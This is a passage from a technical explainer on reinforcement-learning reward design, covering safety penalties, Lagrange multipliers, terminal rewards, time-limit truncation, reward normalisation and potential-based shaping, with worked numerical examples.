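D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of the episode among policies that are sure to end it. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as the outcome depends more on chance. If rewards lie between −0.1 and 1, D is 20 and C is 0.5, the penalty must exceed 1.1 × 20/0.5 = 44, whereas with full control (C = 1) it would only have to exceed 22.

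Computing D and C exactly requires knowledge of every policy, so the algorithm in *ROSARL* instead tracks the highest and lowest value estimates the learner has produced. The penalty for entering an unsafe state is the difference between the two.

If a designer instead accepts some risk for better performance, a fixed penalty can fail at any size. *Safe Value Functions* shows this with one safe state and one failure state. The agent can stay put for a reward of 0, or take a risky action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may be at most 0.01. If θ is the probability of taking the risky action, the risk is 0.1θ, so the best permitted policy has θ = 0.1.

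With a penalty p, the agent maximises 0.1 × θ × (1 − 0.1p). If p is below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, and the agent always fails. If p is above 10, the best choice is θ = 0, and the agent gives up reward that the designer would have let it take. If p is exactly 10, every θ gives a return of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer θ = 0.1. Tuning p more finely cannot fix this, because the penalised return has no term for the permitted level of risk.

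### Constraints with an adjusted penalty

A constrained Markov decision process keeps a cost, such as 1 for each collision, separate from the reward and sets an explicit limit on that cost. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, which is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected total cost within a budget.

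The most common way to solve such a problem still subtracts a penalty. The algorithm multiplies the cost by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. But the training program keeps adjusting λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − budget)).

With a budget of 5 collisions per episode, a step size of 0.1 and λ = 2, an average of 8 collisions raises λ to 2.3, and an average of 3 lowers it to 1.8. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual training loop, which alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ for the current policy. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such algorithms usually learn separate value estimates for the reward and the cost.

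When the budget is zero, the measured cost can never be below it, so λ can only rise or stay the same. The method then in effect searches automatically for a large enough penalty, and a finite one exists where the theorem applies.

The case for constraints is stronger when the budget is above zero. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers who fix a coefficient discover the resulting trade-off only after training, while a budget lets them specify the requirement in its own units. In one example, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. A search over fixed coefficients took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can meet this requirement in one. Their examples come from deep learning in general rather than control, but the tuning problem is the same.

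An adjusted multiplier does not settle by itself, though. In the example with the risky action, if λ is below 10, the agent always takes the risk and fails with probability 0.1, so λ rises in proportion to the 0.09 excess over the budget. Once λ passes 10, the agent never takes the risk, and λ falls in proportion to the unused budget of 0.01. Each fall is a ninth the size of each rise, so the agent takes the risk in about one round of training in ten. The average risk over training matches the budget, but the final policy either always takes the risk or never does, depending on when training stops.

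Larger systems show similar oscillations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the standard update is integral control, which reacts to accumulated error and tends to overshoot. They added terms that respond to the current error and its rate of change, and reported better results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. *Saute RL* (2022) found less benefit. When a simulated car had to drive to a goal, the average safety cost was 13.7 with the modified update and 16.7 with the standard one, and the difference was not significant even after much tuning. *Saute RL*'s own method, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, reduced the safety cost to 0.22 with similar task performance.

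*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that both updates still oscillate and often violate constraints, and that its replacement reduces violations by up to 74%. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers with an adjusted multiplier on several simulated systems. At the end of training, the controllers broke the safety condition 43% of the time on a pendulum (standard deviation 49 percentage points) and 59% of the time on a quadrotor. The paper's alternative overrides unsafe actions as they occur, so it had no violations by construction.

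One direct comparison clearly favours the multiplier over a fixed penalty. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) trained agents to collect data and then move to assigned final positions. All versions used the same learning algorithm, with 30 training runs each. The agents needed 18 steps on average with an adjusted multiplier, 28 with no penalty for missing the final positions, and 106 with a large fixed penalty for unsuccessful attempts. The large penalty may have done much worse than no penalty because an untrained agent fails almost every time, and a penalty that is the same for every failure gives it no information about which attempts came close. The comparison does not test this explanation.

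### Timid agents and unstable learning

Under the assumptions of the theorem, a large penalty cannot make an agent avoid failure by doing nothing useful, unless doing nothing is the best safe policy. The theorem assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that the learner finds the optimal policy. Training usually violates both assumptions, so engineers' frequent objection that large penalties make agents timid may still apply in practice.

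Most learners explore by taking some actions at random. Suppose the route to a goal worth 1 takes ten steps along a cliff edge, with a 1% chance at each step that a random action sends the agent over. The agent arrives 90.4% of the time. Without discounting, the route's expected return is 0.904 − 0.096p, where p is the penalty for falling, and this is negative once p exceeds about 9.5. An agent that could stand still for a return of 0 should then stay put. If the designer switches off the random actions after training, the route becomes safe, but the agent has already learned to avoid it.

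Whether a learner falls into this trap depends on the algorithm. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) cites a textbook example with a cliff. SARSA estimates the value of its current policy, including the random actions, and learns a path away from the edge. Q-learning estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step on and learns the shorter path along the edge.

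Experiments confirm that penalty size affects learning speed. *ROSARL* tested penalties from 0 to 5 for touching lava in a small grid world, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones slowed convergence. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same trade-off for adjusted multipliers, which allow violations if they are too low and slow down learning if they start too high.

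A penalty can also reduce performance by covering too many states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a backup controller took over from a simulated running robot when it judged an action too risky, and the agent received a penalty each time. As the penalty grew, the agent became safer but earned less reward. This does not contradict the theorem, because the penalty applied to interventions, and an agent can trigger an intervention while it can still avoid failure.

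Very large penalties cause numerical trouble when a neural network estimates the values. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 2,147, safe states have values between 0 and 10, while a state just before failure has a value close to −2,147. A 1% error in that value is about 21, twice the range of the safe values, so training that minimises squared error will concentrate on the failures. The two papers by Massiani and colleagues warn of such problems. *Safe Value Functions* also leaves open whether any finite penalty ensures safety when a network represents the values, since changing the estimate for one state then affects the others.

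*CSPO* (2026) adds that large coefficients can increase the random variation in policy updates and lead to overly cautious behaviour. A designer can reduce these effects by setting the penalty only somewhat above the threshold, penalising failure earlier or, if the shelf robot's problem does not arise, raising the discount factor.

Even a tiny penalty can dominate if the algorithm rescales rewards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) studied a method that compares several attempts at the same task and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of those rewards. It tested penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 in a grid world with lava. When it added the penalty to the reward before rescaling, a weight of 0.01 already reduced visits to lava almost to the minimum, and agents reached the goal less often than when it rescaled the reward and the penalty separately. One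 possible reason is that when every attempt in a group misses the goal, the total rewards differ only by the lava penalty, and dividing by their spread makes a difference of 0.01 as large as a difference of 1.

Designers sometimes raise a penalty to make the agent stay farther from danger. The theorem gives no reason to expect this effect, because a path that just misses an obstacle incurs no penalty. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* raised the collision penalty for a simulated robot arm from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs for each value. The distance between the arm and the pillars changed only somewhat, and not reliably. A reward based on that distance produced a margin in every run.

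Random variation in the policy can create such a margin. *Viability of Future Actions* studies algorithms that add a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, weighted by a parameter called the temperature. Near a cliff, fewer actions are safe, so the agent gains less of this bonus and tends to stay away. No finite penalty makes such a policy perfectly safe, because the policy gives every action some probability. But if the penalty is above a finite threshold, a controller that always takes the policy's most probable action is safe. This threshold rises with the temperature.

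The same paper reports a clear case of timidity. A simulated one-legged robot received a penalty of 500 for falling and a steady reward for staying upright. At higher temperatures, the robot learned to hop forward as intended in some training runs, but in others it learned to stand still and collect the steady reward. The penalty was the same throughout, so the change in behavior came from the temperature.

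Constrained algorithms can also produce overly cautious policies. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several that learn from recorded data. On a task in which a four-legged robot runs, two methods with an adjusted multiplier differed widely. BCQ-Lag scored 0.79 for reward with a safety cost of 5.52, while BEAR-Lag scored 0.07 with a cost of 0.12. CPQ, another constrained method, had a reward of 0.01 and no safety cost. The paper's own method reached a reward of 0.78 with a cost of 0.77, so a low cost did not require a low reward here.

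Kwon and colleagues measured a milder version of this trade-off. They applied an adjusted multiplier to policies that had finished training, and it lowered the average cost in all five test environments and the average final return in four. *FAITH* (2026) points out that fixed penalties and adjusted multipliers both make a single policy serve the task and the safety requirement. When the two require opposite changes to the policy, an update that improves safety can undo progress on the task.

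## Large terminal rewards and the incentive to end or prolong an episode

When an episode ends, the agent loses every later reward and avoids every later penalty. If the terminal reward is worth more than continuing, the best policy is to end the episode, even by crashing. Otherwise the agent does better to delay the ending, even when that ending is success.

### Crashing to stop the losses

Designers often subtract a small amount at every step so that the agent hurries. With −1 a step and γ = 0.99, an agent that never finishes gets −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Suppose a crash gives −C in place of that step's −1. An agent that crashes on step k then gets

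−100 × (1 − γ^(k−1)) − C × γ^(k−1),

which is a weighted average of −100 and −C. An agent that cannot reach the goal therefore gains by crashing whenever C is below 100, and the sooner it crashes the better.

An agent that has not yet learned to reach the goal is in the same position. It can only compare the estimated value of crashing with that of endless losses, so it may learn to crash before it finds the goal.

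Even an agent that knows how to reach the goal may end the episode in failure if doing so gives a higher return. Suppose that every move in the corridor gives −1, except that reaching the goal gives 1 and falling into the pit gives 0. From cell 4, walking right to the goal returns −3.95, while walking left into the pit returns −2.97. The best policy in cells 1 to 4 is therefore to walk into the pit. The agent will walk to the goal from cell 1 only if the reward for the pit is below −6.80.

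Positive step rewards create the opposite problem. With +1 a step, an agent that crashes loses up to 100 in future rewards, even without an explicit penalty. It loses just as much by reaching the goal, so it puts off finishing unless the goal gives more than 100. The per-step bonuses in the second section have the same effect.

Standard walking tasks rely heavily on this implicit penalty, the loss of all the bonuses that would have followed. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), the simulated robots receive little or no penalty on the step that ends an episode. HalfCheetah gets an explicit penalty of 1. The four-legged Go1 gets 0, because the task withdraws the bonus for being upright and floors the reward for each step at zero. Ant still receives its usual bonus of 1, minus control and contact costs.

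An experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be. During training, an expert could intervene to stop the policy, which ended the episode. Interventions carried zero reward, yet the policy still learned to avoid them above all else. It moved away from the earlier policy it was supposed to stay close to, and its success rate collapsed. The paper solves this by treating the stop as a truncation.

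The same choice arises for collisions. *ReBound* (2026), on agile driving, shows that when a collision counts as a termination, the Q-value estimates the return only up to the first collision. If the car could back away and drive on, the estimate leaves out the reward it could still collect afterward.

Some designers make terminal rewards large enough to outweigh all the other rewards. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a vehicle to get out of narrow dead ends. It gives 500 for reaching the goal, −500 for a crash and −100 for a minor collision. At each step it also adds the vehicle's speed, its turning rate and its speed towards the exit. At γ = 0.99, driving forever is worth 100 times the average per-step sum of these terms, so the goal reward is larger only if that average is below 5. The designer can easily check this once they know the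 vehicle's top speed.

When the agent decides when to stop, small changes to the terminal reward can shift that decision. An example from outside control is *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which an image model repeatedly edits a picture until it declares the picture finished. The original reward subtracted 0.5 for a wrong declaration and added nothing for a correct one beyond the reward for the picture's quality, so stopping lowered the model's expected reward unless it was certain. The paper then added a bonus for correct declarations and a penalty of 0.5 for editing a picture that was already correct, which lowered the confidence at which stopping breaks even from 100% to 50%. Accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and 112 of the 116 remaining failures were pictures that the model had wrongly declared finished. The comparison used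 one seed, but the break-even calculation predicts this kind of failure.

Ending an episode can also keep an agent from learning the best policy, even when that policy is unchanged, because it cuts exploration short. In a grid world in *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, falling into a pit gave +5 and ended the episode. The best policy was still to go to the goal, which had a value of 6.38, compared with about 4.0 for the pit. But the pit was closer to the start, and in all ten training runs the agent learned to end in a pit. Every training episode had also ended in a pit, so the agent rarely had a chance to learn about the goal.

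### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer who finds that an agent crashes on purpose might add a constant to every reward so that none is negative. Without termination, this cannot change the best policy. If c is the constant, the new return is

(R₁ + c) + γ(R₂ + c) + γ²(R₃ + c) + … = G + c/(1 − γ).

Every policy gains the same amount, so their order stays the same. The same is true if every episode has the same fixed length.

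If the episode terminates on step K, the sum stops there and the added return is

c × (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ).

This amount depends on K. A positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

In the corridor with the original rewards of 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else, adding or subtracting a small constant can change the best policy. If the designer adds a constant c greater than 1/99 ≈ 0.0101 to every reward, the agent never enters the goal, because entering gives 1 + c and staying outside forever gives 100c. If the designer subtracts more than about 0.12 from every reward, an agent in cell 1 jumps into the pit, because the extra penalties on the nine-move walk to the goal outweigh the discounted goal reward.

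To make the shift harmless again, the designer has to keep applying it after the episode ends. Terminating is equivalent to entering an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. Adding c to those rewards too is the same as adding γc/(1 − γ) to the terminal reward, on top of the c that the last step already receives. With c = −1 and γ = 0.99, the terminal reward needs an extra −99, which brings its total change to −100, the value of losing 1 at every step forever.

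Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Adding a constant c to the reward is the same as potential-based shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state. But policy invariance requires a potential of zero at terminal states, so the amount added on the last step must be c/(1 − γ) instead of c. They point out that an earlier analysis of reward shifts left out this condition.

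### Time limits mistaken for endings

A time limit can create the same incentives by accident. As the first section explained, a learner should keep the estimated value of the next state after a truncation and drop it only after a termination. The size of the error depends on how often the limit applies. Suppose an agent stays in one state for whole episodes of 200 steps and receives r each time. One update in 200 wrongly sets the future to zero, so the estimate settles at

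r/(1 − 0.99 × 199/200) ≈ 66.9r

instead of 100r. With −1 a step, endless failure appears to cost 67, and with +1 a step, endless delay appears to be worth only 67. A designer who tunes terminal rewards with this error in the program may find that the policy changes when somebody corrects it.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* works through an example with two goals on a grid, worth 50 and 20. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and the episode stops after three steps. In any cell that is not next to a goal, a learner that treats the time limit as a termination uses the value of the next cell in only two-thirds of its updates:

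v = ⅔ × (−1 + γ × best neighbouring v) + ⅓ × (−1).

The value is 49 next to the large goal and falls to 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0 over the next three cells. An agent four moves from the large goal and one move from the small one would choose the small goal, worth 19, because going to the large goal appears to be worth only 12. Without a time limit, the correct value of going to the large goal from there is 44.6. When the learner kept the next state's value at time-outs, it learned to go to the large goal from everywhere.

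That correction is right only if the time limit is there just for convenience in training. If the task really lasts three steps, an agent that starts too far from both goals should stay put to avoid the penalty for moving. To learn this, its state must include the remaining time. A simpler example in the paper has two states. Jumping from the first to the second gives a reward of 1, but each later step in the second gives −1. The best policy is to jump on the last step, which an agent cannot do if it cannot observe the time.

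In the paper's experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that could observe the remaining time learned to dive forward just before the limit to gain distance. An agent without this information, trained with no discounting, learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. An agent that treated the limit as a truncation trained on episodes of only 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

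The error also affects learners that store and reuse old experience. As the policy improves, time-outs happen in different places, and the stored time-outs become misleading. On a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, performance fell quickly as the store grew. With the corrected update, the size of the store made almost no difference.

### Absorbing states in imitation learning

In imitation learning, the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, and the program often has to construct the reward. One common method trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent receives more reward when D is higher. Nobody chooses a reward for the absorbing state after the episode, so it is 0 by default.

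*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that assigning zero reward after termination biases the agent in adversarial imitation learning. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. The reward log D is always negative, so the agent gains by ending it. Both effects occur however accurate the discriminator is.

In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent could instead go from state 2 back to state 1 once before finishing. Against this looping agent, the best discriminator gives 0.301 for the move from state 1 to state 2, 0.477 for the move into the goal, and 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. At γ = 0.99 the returns are:

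- expert's route: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.773
- route with one loop: 0.301 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.301 + 0.970 × 0.477 = 1.059

The agent gets a higher return for imitating the expert badly. The expert's route would earn more only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the last.

The bias can also make a method appear to work. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. On Hopper, it still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, because most of the task is staying upright longer. On tasks where a robot arm should finish quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

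Even when the reward can take either sign, agents often learn to end the episode early, because the discriminator easily recognises their clumsy actions early in training and gives mostly negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues instead let the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state. This reward encourages the agent to end the episode if the expert's episodes end in success, and discourages it from falling if the expert never falls. In principle, the program could add this reward in one sum at termination, as with the constant shift above, but they found this much less stable in practice.

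### Constraints that end the episode

Some methods enforce constraints through termination. The training program ends the stream of rewards with a probability δ that grows with the violation, instead of subtracting a penalty. In practice, it multiplies the current reward and the weight of all later rewards by 1 − δ. The designer can then use an ordinary learning algorithm without a separate value estimate for each constraint.

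*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. Collisions with the body, falls and hard foot impacts immediately end all later reward. For softer constraints, such as joint speed limits, the maximum δ rises from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training. The low starting value is meant to keep the robot from becoming too cautious early on.

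The factor 1 − δ also shrinks every other penalty in the reward. Suppose a step gives 1 for the task and subtracts 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. If the robot also breaks a speed limit and δ is 0.25, the total becomes −1.5, so the violation improves the reward. Excessive power use and limit violations tend to occur together, because fast, forceful movements use a lot of power and also break speed and torque limits. Violating a hard constraint sets δ to 1, which removes the power penalty entirely.

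If the total reward is positive, a violation still lowers it. With a power penalty of 0.4, the total would fall from 0.6 to 0.45, even though the penalty shrinks to 0.3. The incentive to avoid violations reverses only when the current reward or the future value is negative, but a designer cannot easily rule this out when the reward contains several penalties.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore make every term non-negative. They add exp(−P/μ) rather than subtract the power P, where μ is half the nominal peak power. This term is 1 at rest and 0.14 at peak power. They treat jerky actions the same way and rescale the stability measure to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 1 − δ then cannot increase the return.

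Non-negative rewards favour long episodes, as a positive constant does. This is not a problem for the lunar robot, which has to reach a pose and hold it until a ten-second limit. A robot that should finish and stop would need a goal reward large enough to outweigh the rewards it gives up by ending the episode early.

In simulation, the trained robot placed its hand with a mean error of 3.22 cm and broke no hard constraints. It broke soft constraints for as little as a tenth of the time that a robot trained without constraints did. These results support the method as a whole, but the comparison does not measure how much the non-negative rewards contributed.

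### What large rewards do to a neural network

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best policy, with or without termination, but it can stop a neural network from learning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested this on Catch, a simple game, with 12 seeds for each setting. A standard learner scored 0.993 with the normal rewards and 0.002 with rewards 1,000 times as large.

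van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain part of the reason. A network usually learns by reducing the squared difference between its output and a target. The update to its lower layers is proportional to the error multiplied by the weights of the last layer, and both grow with the size of the targets. Doubling the targets therefore makes these updates four times as large, and targets 100 times larger make them 10,000 times as large. Big updates can push the network into a region where all its estimates are poor.

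Terminal rewards are also harder to learn from when they are rare. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps and only the last gives a large reward, about 77% of random batches of 256 stored steps contain no such reward. The learner therefore makes many small corrections and then a very large one, which also disturbs its estimates for other states.

#### Clipping

The simplest remedy is to clip rewards to a fixed range. DQN, the program that learned to play many Atari games in 2015, used a range of −1 to 1. Eating a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can give 1,600 points, but DQN received a reward of 1. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, an agent trained this way maximises how often it gets a reward rather than how much it gets, which can lead to different behaviour.

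Clipping can be dangerous for a controller. With the dead-end vehicle's rewards, it would give a minor collision and a crash the same reward of −1. It would also undo any penalty the designer set above the safety threshold.

#### Adaptive normalisation

van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, which subtracts a running average μ from each target and divides by a running spread σ. Whenever μ and σ change, the method also adjusts the last layer so that the network's actual predictions stay the same:

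new weights = weights × σ/new σ,  new offset = (σ × offset + μ − new μ)/new σ.

The method updates σ before it trains on a new target, so a sudden large target cannot cause an unlimited error. The normalised target is at most √((1 − β)/β) in size, where β is the step size for the running averages. With β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100, even if the original target is a million.

On Catch, Pop-Art solved the problem when rewards were 1,000 times larger, and the learner using it scored 0.996. When rewards were 1,000 times smaller, the learners with and without Pop-Art both stayed close to random play.

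Similar results come from Atari games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent trained on 57 games. Without clipping or normalisation, it learned nothing on at least half of them. The running average exceeded 2,500 in one game and never passed 15 in another.

Normalisation keeps small differences small relative to a rare large value. Suppose safe states have values between 0 and 10, and one target in a thousand is −2,147, the penalty from the earlier example. The standard deviation is then about 68, so normalisation shrinks a difference of 1 between two safe states to about 0.015. Learning becomes more stable, but the learner may still be slow to distinguish a good safe action from a mediocre one.

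The optimiser also matters. The widely used optimiser Adam divides each update by a running measure of its recent size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that this seems to cancel many differences of scale when the network predicts a single value. However, this affects only the overall scale of the rewards and cannot rebalance a large terminal reward against small step rewards in the same return.

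#### Transformed targets

Another option is to compress large targets and leave small ones almost unchanged. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, do this in DreamerV3, a program that learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Their function is

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1),

and the program applies the inverse function to read out a prediction. The table compares it with clipping and with an older square-root transform that *Return-based Scaling* describes, sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1).

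| Original number | Clipped | Square root | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.32 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1 | 21.4 | 6.22 |
| −2,147 | −1 | −45.3 | −7.67 |

With symlog, the penalty for a crash stays larger than the penalty for a bump, a difference that clipping can erase. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version by the same group, adds that symlog needs no running statistics and that the network doesn't have to be adjusted when a new extreme value appears.

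Compression distorts averages, though. If a state leads to 0 or 100 with equal probability, its value is 50, but a network trained on the squared error of the symlog targets would predict the average of 0 and 4.62, which converts back to only 9.05. This could make an agent badly underestimate the effect of a rare crash.

DreamerV3 therefore predicts rewards and returns by assigning probabilities to a fixed set of numbers, spaced closely near zero and widely further out. It expresses each training target as a mixture of the two nearest numbers. Its prediction is the average of all the numbers, weighted by their probabilities, which in the example is again 50. The training error depends only on the probabilities, so a target of 10,000 does not produce larger updates than a target of 10.

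Hafner and colleagues also divide the returns used to choose actions by their range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, but only when that range exceeds 1. Always dividing by the range would magnify noise when rewards are rare. Because the range ignores the extremes, a crash penalty that affects fewer than 5% of the returns has little effect on the scale of the others.

### A rule for the size of a success reward

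A large bonus can hinder learning even when it is the same in every state. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that a language model might write for pushing an object, which is a bonus b for touching the object minus the distance to the target. In their simplified version, the agent is a point on a plane that always touches the object, so it receives b at every step. The ten agents they trained with b = 1 had a clearly better success rate than the ten they trained with b = 10.

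Their explanation is that the larger bonus makes all positions look almost the same. If the distance varies between 0 and 1, the reward varies between 0 and 1 when b = 1 and between 9 and 10 when b = 10. The bonus is a constant shift, so without termination both versions have the same best policy. If reaching the target ended the episode, the larger bonus would also have given the agent more reason to delay reaching it. Their main training algorithm also treats time-outs as terminations, an error that grows with the bonus. The experiment does not separate these effects.

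To avoid tuning such bonuses by hand, they calculate the reward for success from the other rewards:

success reward = 10 × T × max(sum of the bonuses on that step, 1),

where T is the maximum length of an episode. They prove that this is at least ten times the sum of all rewards collected on the way, provided that every bonus is at least as large on the final step as on any earlier one. With T = 1,000 and bonuses that add up to 1, the success reward is 10,000 and the agent can collect at most about 1,000 beforehand. With bonuses of 10, the figures are 100,000 and 10,000.

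The proof adds up rewards without discounting, but the agents trained with γ = 0.99. Collecting bonuses of 1 forever is then worth 100, so a success reward of 10,000 is a hundred times larger than necessary when success is one step away, but this margin shrinks with delay. Discounted to the start of the episode, success on step k is worth 10,000 × 0.99^(k−1), which exceeds 100 only if k is at most 459. On step 1,000 it is worth 0.44. If the agent would have to give up the bonuses to reach the goal, the rule works only for tasks it can finish in fewer than about 460 steps. With γ = 0.999, the rule would cover the whole episode.

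The rule also does not stop an agent from failing on purpose. Failure ends the episode, so an agent that has not yet found success and loses reward at every step for its distance from the goal gains by failing early. Turcato and colleagues address this in their instructions to the language model by recommending positive rewards whenever an episode can end before the agent reaches the goal.

For each of three simple simulated tasks, the language model wrote ten reward functions with the rule and ten without it, and ten agents were trained on each. Agents trained with the rule consistently solved all three tasks, while the others were much less reliable. On ten tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, the method reached high success rates in most, while rewards based only on distance solved a few. A terminal reward of 10,000 or more therefore did not prevent these networks from learning, but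 the robot comparison does not isolate its effect because the step rewards also changed.

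## When added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Most of the additions described so far can change the best policy, so the designer has to choose their size carefully. Potential-based shaping, which the second section mentioned, never changes it, whatever its size. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell says that the optimal policies with the added reward are exactly the optimal policies without it. This is true for any dynamics and any Φ, even a badly chosen one. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, Porteus established a similar result in 1975.

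### The proof

The proof starts from the equations for the optimal values in the first section, which together make up the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ × max Q\*(s′, a′)].

Here "max" means the largest value over the actions a′ available in the next state. The first step is to subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R − Φ(s) + γ × max Q\*(s′, a′)].

The next step is to add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, the subtraction can go inside the maximum:

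Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

Now write Q′(s, a) for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[R + F + γ × max Q′(s′, a′)],

which is the Bellman equation for the process with the added reward. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the shaped Q-values are the original ones minus Φ(s). In any given state, every action loses the same amount, and the best action stays the best.

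For example, suppose Φ is 10 in cell 5 of the corridor and 0 elsewhere. The Q-values in cell 5 were 0.961 for right, 0.951 for staying and 0.941 for left. The added reward lowers each by 10, to −9.039, −9.049 and −9.059, so going right is still best by the same margin.

Klassen points out that the same identity holds for the values of every policy, optimal or not. From a given starting state, shaping lowers every policy's return by Φ of that state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return with the shaped reward also falls 0.05 short with the base reward. The unchanged ranking helps when a controller's neural network is too small to represent the optimal policy, because the best policy it can represent also stays the same.

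### A bonus region as a potential

The potential of 10 in cell 5 gives the agent a bonus for entering the cell, as an ordinary bonus region would. It also subtracts reward for staying and for leaving. The table shows an agent that enters from cell 4, stays for two more steps and leaves for cell 6.

| Move | Shaping reward | Discount weight | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters cell 5 | 0.99 × 10 − 0 = +9.9 | 1 | +9.900 |
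| Stays | 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 | 0.99 | −0.099 |
| Stays | −0.1 | 0.980 | −0.098 |
| Leaves | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0.970 | −9.703 |

The contributions add up to zero, as they would for a visit of any length. If the agent stays for n extra steps, those steps subtract 9.9 × (1 − γⁿ) in total and leaving subtracts 9.9 × γⁿ, which together cancel the 9.9 from entering. If the agent never leaves, it loses 0.1 at every step forever, which also comes to 9.9 when discounted to the moment of entry.

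The shaping term therefore gives the agent a reward on entry, subtracts 1% of the potential for each step it stays, and subtracts the full potential when it leaves. An ordinary bonus has no such deductions, so the agent can increase its return by staying longer or coming back. The potential changes the return by the same amount on every route from a given starting cell. For example, an agent that starts in cell 5 loses 10 if it leaves at once and 0.1/0.01 = 10 if it stays forever.

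A potential can still affect learning, because the agent receives the added reward of 9.9 before any negative reward offsets it.

The theorem also limits what a penalty region can do. With Φ = −10 in cell 5, the agent loses 9.9 on entry but gets 0.1 for each step it stays and 10 when it leaves. If entering cell 5 is optimal under the base reward, it is still optimal with this penalty. To add a safety requirement missing from the base reward, a designer needs a term that changes the best policy, such as the penalties in the third section.

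Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, notes that designers sometimes leave out the discount factor and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This differs from the correct term by (1 − γ)Φ(s′). In the example, this adds a bonus of 0.1 for every arrival in cell 5, including staying there, which accidentally creates an ordinary bonus region. With a goal reward of 1, the bonus is large enough to keep the agent in that cell forever.

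The mistake is less harmful when the potential is minus the distance to the goal. The leftover term is then a small per-step penalty proportional to that distance, which favours getting closer to the goal. Like any per-step penalty, it can also give the agent a reason to end the episode by failing.

### What the converse says

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping term is not potential-based, then for some dynamics and base reward, adding it makes the agent prefer a suboptimal policy. The term may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in the designer's actual task.

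The second section's bonus of 1 for every arrival in cell 5 keeps an agent there forever when the goal gives 100, but not when the goal gives 200. The two cases have the same shaping term and dynamics, and differ only in the base reward.

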